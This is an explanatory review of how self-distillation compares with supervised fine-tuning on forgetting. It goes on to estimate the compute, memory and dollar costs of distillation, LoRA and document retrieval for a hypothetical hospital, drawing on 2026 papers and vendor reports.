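In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of why self-distillation can cause less forgetting than SFT. They treat a solution as a path through a network of reasoning states. Most moves along the path are routine, such as rearranging an equation, and a few are the key steps that solve the problem. In their version of self-distillation, the teacher receives a hint that names only the key steps, so training changes the model only where those steps begin. SFT trains the model on every move, including the routine ones.

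Suppose algebra and probability problems share a routine state, but the probability solutions always make a different move from it than the algebra solutions do. SFT on probability then teaches the model to make that move in algebra too. If 40% of the old correct algebra paths pass through such conflicts and all paths were equally likely, enough SFT will reduce the model's success at algebra to at most 60% of its former level. Under self-distillation with hints, the model is guaranteed by the theorem to keep its algebra skill through any amount of later training.

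That guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that related tasks conflict only at routine moves, which hint-based training leaves alone. Uemura and Suzuki acknowledge that this assumption is strong. SDFT also gives its teacher a complete answer rather than a list of key steps, so its corrections may be spread over far more of the solution.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on algebra and then probability, using hints that changed the teacher's predictions only where the student had gone wrong. The model kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but lost much of them with SFT. This supports the idea that narrower corrections cause less forgetting, although the researchers also capped the size of the teacher's corrections, which would limit forgetting too.

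According to the theory, self-distillation also has drawbacks. It leaves the routine moves unchanged, including the original model's mistakes in them, which SFT can correct. And if the student almost never reaches some part of the network, it receives no training there, so it can score well on complete problems and still fail when it has to continue from an unfamiliar halfway point.

### Limiting what the student copies

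Several later methods change how much the student takes from its better-informed copy. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, replace the teacher's prediction $T$ with a target between it and the student's prediction $P$:

$$Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}$$

The student stays as it is when $\lambda=0$ and follows the teacher completely, as in SDFT, when $\lambda=1$. For example, if the student gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then $\lambda=0.5$ makes the target 0.5 for each. Anchored Learning uses the same kind of mixture with a fixed proportion. iSDFT instead sets $\lambda$ separately for each token, so that the target contains a chosen amount of the teacher's information.

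Many small steps can still add up to a large change, so iSDFT also penalises distance from a frozen copy of the original model. Across four models and two tasks, models learned the new task better with iSDFT than with SDFT in seven of eight cases and equally well in the other. General scores stayed within half a point of the original in 73% of tests, compared with 52% for the best alternative.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) removes the slow part of SDFT, in which the student writes an answer at every training step. Its method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), trains on the expert's answer, as SFT does, but at each position the student learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that was given the whole answer. Reasonable alternatives to the expert's word therefore keep some of their probability. The table gives accuracy on software tool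 calls after training on them, followed by the average score on five general tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0% / 64.4% | 60.8% / 59.7% | 55.7% / 61.7% | 66.3% / 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1% / 62.0% | 62.9% / 57.0% | 60.8% / 60.4% | 71.1% / 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6% / 66.0% | 66.0% / 64.0% | 35.1% / 66.0% | 67.0% / 64.8% |
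| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7% / 63.6% | 62.9% / 60.8% | 63.9% / 59.1% | 65.0% / 61.2% |

Every model learned the most with GCD, but GCD preserved general ability only slightly better than SFT. SDFT preserved it best in three of the four models, which supports the idea that training on the student's own text reduces forgetting.

Ambient SFT (November 2026) matches the old model only at a high temperature, where unlikely words have more influence on the comparison.

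### When the model cannot use the example

In the same table, SDFT preserved all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's general ability but made it worse at the task it was trained on. The model's average accuracy across tool use and three sets of science questions fell from 48.0% to 41.4%, while SFT raised it to 70.5%. Zhu and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have found the best settings for SDFT.

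They suggest that the student's early answers in an unfamiliar field are often wrong, and that the teacher grades wrong answers unreliably. The teacher may also be too weak. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but 4 points higher with the 7-billion model and 7 points higher with the 14-billion model. They attribute the trend to larger models making better use of examples in the prompt. Llama's poor result suggests that model size alone doesn't reliably predict how well distillation will work.

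Self-distillation can also hurt long reasoning, even in capable models. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models on competition mathematics. Self-distillation from a teacher that had seen extra information, such as a solution, lowered accuracy by as much as 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from solving 60% of the problems to about 50%. The loss was larger when the teacher had more information that the student lacked, and it was largest when the models had room to reason at length. A teacher that has been given the solution has little need to explore or check its work, so its grades may discourage these habits in a student that still needs them. The medical questions on which SDFT improved Olmo-3-7B-Think may have depended less on these habits.

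It is also hard to produce a large change in behaviour with SDFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues could not easily use it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Some students also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though only the teacher had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly solved this.

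A developer can check for some of these problems before training by giving the model a few dozen of the training questions with the expert's answer in each prompt. Someone who knows the subject then reads the model's reasoning, because a model can score well just by copying the final answer. If the reasoning is wrong or only repeats the expert's answer, gentle SFT or a separate, stronger teacher is a better choice than using the model as its own teacher.

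## What full fine-tuning and distillation cost

Distilling a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student) can take less than half the computing of fully fine-tuning the large one. Most of the saving comes from training fewer weights, and the saving disappears if the teacher has to generate several answers for each one worth keeping. Even then, a heavily used student can recover the extra training computing because it takes much less computing to run.

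### Rules of thumb

To process a token, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that this takes about four more, for a total of six. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens,

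$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2ND, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

The first formula applies to writing text and to scoring it. Both formulas leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts but not for long reasoning. For a text of 32,768 tokens and a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula gives about two-thirds more computing than the first formula. Many recent large models use only some of their weights for each token. For those, $N$ is the number of weights in use, although memory has to hold all of them.

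The usual memory figure for full fine-tuning with Adam, which AdamW slightly modifies, is 16 bytes per weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks this down into 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to set each step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure. Running a model without training needs only the 2 bytes for the weight itself.

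Training also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights needs 24 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule, plus about 60 for the intermediate results from a batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most of these results when needed cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds about a third to the computation.

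### A worked budget

Suppose a hospital wants to train on 100 million tokens. It can fully fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights, or distill that model into one with 8 billion. The table leaves out the compute for reading prompts and the memory for intermediate results.

| Method | Operations, in units of $10^{19}$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tune the 70B model | 4.20 | 1,120 GB |
| Off-policy distillation | 1.40 for the teacher to write + 0.48 to train the student = 1.88 | 140 GB to write, then 128 GB to train |
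| On-policy distillation | 0.16 for the student to write + 1.40 for the teacher to grade + 0.48 to train = 2.04 | 268 GB with both models loaded |
| Fully fine-tune the 8B model on existing data | 0.48 | 128 GB |

Distillation is cheaper than fine-tuning the large model, but it costs about four times as much as fine-tuning the small model on data the hospital already has. A teacher is therefore worth paying for only if the student learns more from it than from the existing data, or if the existing data contain no usable answers.

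The saving also depends on the student being small. If the 70B model is its own teacher in on-policy distillation, it needs two operations per weight to generate each token, two to score it and six to train on it. The total is $7.0\times10^{19}$ operations, about 1.7 times as many as ordinary fine-tuning, and SDFT took even more in practice. The large savings Lu reported were relative to reinforcement learning, so they don't apply here.

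### When distillation costs more

If the hospital's checks reject three of every four answers, the teacher has to write 400 million tokens, which takes $5.6\times10^{19}$ operations. Training the student brings the total to $6.1\times10^{19}$, nearly 50% more than fully fine-tuning the large model. With no rejected answers, fine-tuning the teacher on medical records before distilling it would bring the total to the same figure, because training on one token takes as much computation as writing three.

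More generally, let $k$ be the number of answers that the teacher writes for each one kept, $N_T$ the size of the teacher and $N_S$ the size of the student. Off-policy distillation takes less computing than one pass of full fine-tuning if

$$k < 3\left(1-\frac{N_S}{N_T}\right)$$

For these two models the limit is about 2.7 answers.

But most people train more than once. If the hospital compares five learning rates, fully fine-tuning the 70B model takes $21\times10^{19}$ operations. Distillation takes $8.0\times10^{19}$, even if the teacher generates four answers for each one kept, because the same text can be used in every run. On-policy distillation needs new text for each run and would take $10.2\times10^{19}$.

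The student also saves computing whenever someone uses it. Each token takes $1.4\times10^{11}$ operations with the 70B model and $0.16\times10^{11}$ with the 8B model, about a ninth as many. In the single run with four answers for each one kept, the student repays its extra training cost after

$$\frac{(6.08-4.20)\times10^{19}}{(1.40-0.16)\times10^{11}} \approx 150 \text{ million tokens}$$

At 1,000 answers a day of 500 tokens each, that takes about ten months.

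This assumes that both models write answers of the same length. If the student needs 4,400 tokens where the large model needs 500, it saves nothing, and some distilled students have kept generating until they reached the token limit. An 8B model fine-tuned on existing data costs the same to run as the student, so the student never recovers the extra cost of distillation through cheaper running and has to justify it with better answers.

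Distillation can also shorten prompts and outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 405B long, detailed prompts and trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to produce the same results from short ones. For summaries, the teacher could use up to 1,024 tokens to write four successively denser versions, while a single summary was limited to 256 tokens. At those limits, an 8B student writing one summary needs about 1/200 of the computing that the teacher needs to write four. The approach suits summaries better than mathematics, where student models need to write out their working.

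### From operations to chip-hours

The number of operations is a poor guide to running time, because generating text is slow for the number of operations it takes. A model has to load its weights from memory for every token it generates, whereas it can train on or grade a whole text in parallel.

In its estimates of AI companies' training costs, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining and SFT use 15–35% of a chip's maximum speed, and that reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, uses 5–20%. It assumes a chip costs 1.50 to 3.00 dollars an hour. The next table applies the midpoints of these ranges to an Nvidia H100, which can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, using the lower speed for generating text and the higher speed for everything else.

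| Method | Chip-hours | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tune the 70B model | 47 | 105 |
| Off-policy distillation | 36 | 82 |
| On-policy distillation | 24 | 55 |
| Fully fine-tune the 8B model on existing data | 5 | 12 |

Off-policy distillation loses most of its advantage over full fine-tuning because the large teacher model has to generate the training text, which is slow. If the teacher runs at 5% of the chip's maximum speed while generating, distillation takes 83 chip-hours, more than full fine-tuning. On-policy distillation uses less compute because the small model generates the text and the teacher only scores it.

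That advantage depends on keeping the chips in use. According to Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B Models 40x Faster with TRL*, on-policy training became up to 40 times faster after engineers grouped requests into batches and sent the teacher's probabilities in a more compact format. Both changes leave the number of operations in the budget the same.

Memory can also be an obstacle when the teacher and student are loaded together. Multiverse Computing (2026), a model compression company, avoids this by storing the teacher's most likely tokens in advance. This works for a fixed set of texts, but not when the student keeps generating new ones.

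### Prices, people and permission

Most projects spend much more than a hundred dollars to fine-tune a 70B model, because the chips are only part of the cost. The hospital also has to pay for engineers, failed runs and tests for forgetting.

Someone who can't run the teacher has to buy its answers. In August 2026, Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, charged $1.98 per million tokens generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro if the customer could wait about a day, and $0.44 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost $198 or $44. If the teacher generated four answers for each one kept, 100 million kept tokens from DeepSeek would cost $792, plus the charge for prompt tokens.

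Human checks can cost more than that. If an answer averages 500 tokens, the training text contains 200,000 answers. Checking 1% of them at three minutes each takes 100 hours, and in medicine or law that work requires expensive specialists. Full fine-tuning avoids this expense only if good answers already exist. If experts would have to write them from scratch, paying for a teacher model's answers and checking a sample could save far more than any difference in computing costs.

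Hosting can also cancel the savings from a smaller model. Together AI charges for fine-tuning by the token but for hosting the finished model on dedicated hardware by the minute (*Pricing*). A clinic that asks twenty questions a day would pay for a student model that sits idle most of the day, and might spend less by paying to use the large model only when needed.

Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, advises against using cloud platforms for restricted data. It recommends local training, which takes more work to set up. Distillation raises the same concern if the prompts contain patient records and the teacher model runs on another company's computers.

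Some model providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, so the hospital has to read the teacher's licence before it collects any text. Distillation is also a political issue. In July 2026, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of stealing intellectual property through distillation to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers responded that there was no evidence for this.

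### Does the teacher already exist?

The hospital's budget treats the 70B teacher as free because someone else trained it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, show how much depends on that. They compared distillation with ordinary pretraining for models that start from nothing. With the rules of thumb in place of their more exact count, the cost of distillation is

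$$C \approx 6N_SD_S + 2N_TD_S + 6N_TD_T$$

where $D_S$ is the number of tokens that the student trains on and $D_T$ the number that the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training, the second the teacher's predictions and the third the teacher's own training. With the hospital's figures, the first two terms give the total for off-policy distillation in the table. The second term nearly disappears if many students share stored predictions, and the third if the teacher already exists.

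Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training text and its teacher's loss. Two results matter most for cost:

- If the teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training at equal compute, but only up to a limit. The limit is higher for larger students.
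- If someone has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training of the student is always the better use of the same compute.

The limit exists because a model trained directly on enough text can become as good as its size allows, while a distilled student usually learns its teacher's errors too. Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, which Busbridge and colleagues attribute to a gap between the two in learning ability, not just in size. When they counted the compute for both the teacher's training and its predictions, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

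The exact limits don't carry over to fine-tuning, where the student has already learned a great deal, and a lower loss on web text may not mean better reasoning. The same method of counting compute still applies. If the hospital has to fine-tune its teacher first, one student takes $6.1\times10^{19}$ operations, but if five departments each distil their own student from that teacher, the compute falls to $2.7\times10^{19}$ operations per student. A hundred million tokens is also very little compared with pretraining, which probably favours distillation, provided the teacher performs well on the subject.

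### Results from real projects

Together AI used distillation to teach Qwen3.8-27B to translate into Lao. The model had been answering in Thai, a closely related language, when asked for Lao. *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the student reached 93% of its teacher's score without losing its Thai.

Together AI sells the training service it used, so it is reporting on its own product. Still, Thai was a good skill to check, since fine-tuning often does the most damage to skills close to the new one. Mathematics and code would need separate tests. By the rules of thumb, training all the weights of a 27B model on 100 million tokens takes $1.6\times10^{19}$ operations, or about 40 dollars of computing on the earlier assumptions. Customers pay more because the price must also cover the vendor's other costs and the teacher's answers.

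Some distillation projects are very small. KordAI made *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B*, which translates between Thai and English, by training Qwen3-8B on about 8,000 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It saved memory by using LoRA and storing the model's weights in only 4 bits each. Distillation doesn't always make a student better overall. To make *Kiwen-27B*, the developer beyoru took the same Qwen model as Together AI and trained it on long reasoning from Kimi K3, but warns that the result is "not a broadly stronger model".

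The biggest savings claimed are in running costs. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes a financial model that the company CTGT built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. It scored 83.6% on a test of financial reasoning, compared with 81.9% for Kimi K3, at 1/160 of Kimi K3's cost per question. This is also a vendor's account. The percentages fit 199 and 195 correct answers out of 238, so the lead is probably four questions, and both models had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which may have hurt Kimi K3 if it reasons at greater length. CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash, not Kimi K3, and found that a model trained on its own outputs scored just as well, so a customer could have avoided paying for a stronger teacher on that task.

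### LoRA on the large model

LoRA avoids most of the memory that full fine-tuning of a large model needs. A frozen weight needs no gradient, no more precise copy and no running averages, so it takes 2 bytes instead of 16. If the added correction has 200 million numbers, training the 70B model takes about 143 gigabytes, compared with 1,120 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA saves less computing than memory. Half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, and LoRA skips nearly all of that work. The other half still has to carry the error back through the whole model, so training takes about four operations per weight for each token instead of six. For the hospital's 100 million tokens, that makes $2.8\times10^{19}$ operations, still more than distillation needs when every generated answer is kept. The adapted model also takes as much computing to run as the original. LoRA on the 8B model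 would need the least computing and memory for training, at $0.32\times10^{19}$ operations and little more than 16 gigabytes.

LoRA can make it possible to train models that few organisations could fully fine-tune. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so by the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning would need about 45 terabytes of memory. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running such models, used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train a version of Kimi K3 that stores most weights in about 4 bits each. In 12 hours, the model went from solving 13 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (43.3%) to solving 23 (76.7%). The starting score is low for such a capable model, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the token limit.

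For a hospital with few users, LoRA on the large model is often simpler than distillation and may give better answers. With many users, the student model's lower running costs matter more. LoRA costs little, but the model can learn less about the subject than it would with full fine-tuning.

### Supplying documents

The hospital could also leave the large model untouched and give it relevant documents with each question. This needs no training and causes no forgetting, but the model has to process the documents every time. If a question comes with eleven abstracts of 300 tokens each, processing them takes the 70B model about $4.6\times10^{14}$ operations, so the hospital could answer about 90,000 such questions before the extra processing used as much computing as one full fine-tune. To update the material, the hospital would replace a document instead of training again.

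*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested how much medical fine-tuning still helps when a model is given documents to work from. Models were asked to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and three other language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5. The table compares Gemma 27B with MedGemma 27B, its medical version.

| What the model received | Gemma | MedGemma | Difference |
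|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Abstracts of all the combined studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| Five search results per query | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten search results per query | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| The right abstracts with their claims reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The general model did better with the right abstracts than the medical model did without them. When both had them, the medical model's lead was about two-thirds smaller. Ha and colleagues conclude that good search is a better investment than medical fine-tuning.

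The rows for realistic search make that conclusion less certain. With five results per query, MedGemma kept a lead of 0.31, not far below its lead without documents. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the lead may be noise, but medical training may also help a model when the search misses something. These scores are also for summarising evidence, and calculations such as those in MedCalc may depend more on training.

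The last row shows a risk for both models. When Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in the abstracts, every model they tested wrote a false conclusion from them and scored lower than with no documents. A hospital that relies on documents therefore has to pay someone to keep the collection accurate for as long as the system is in use.
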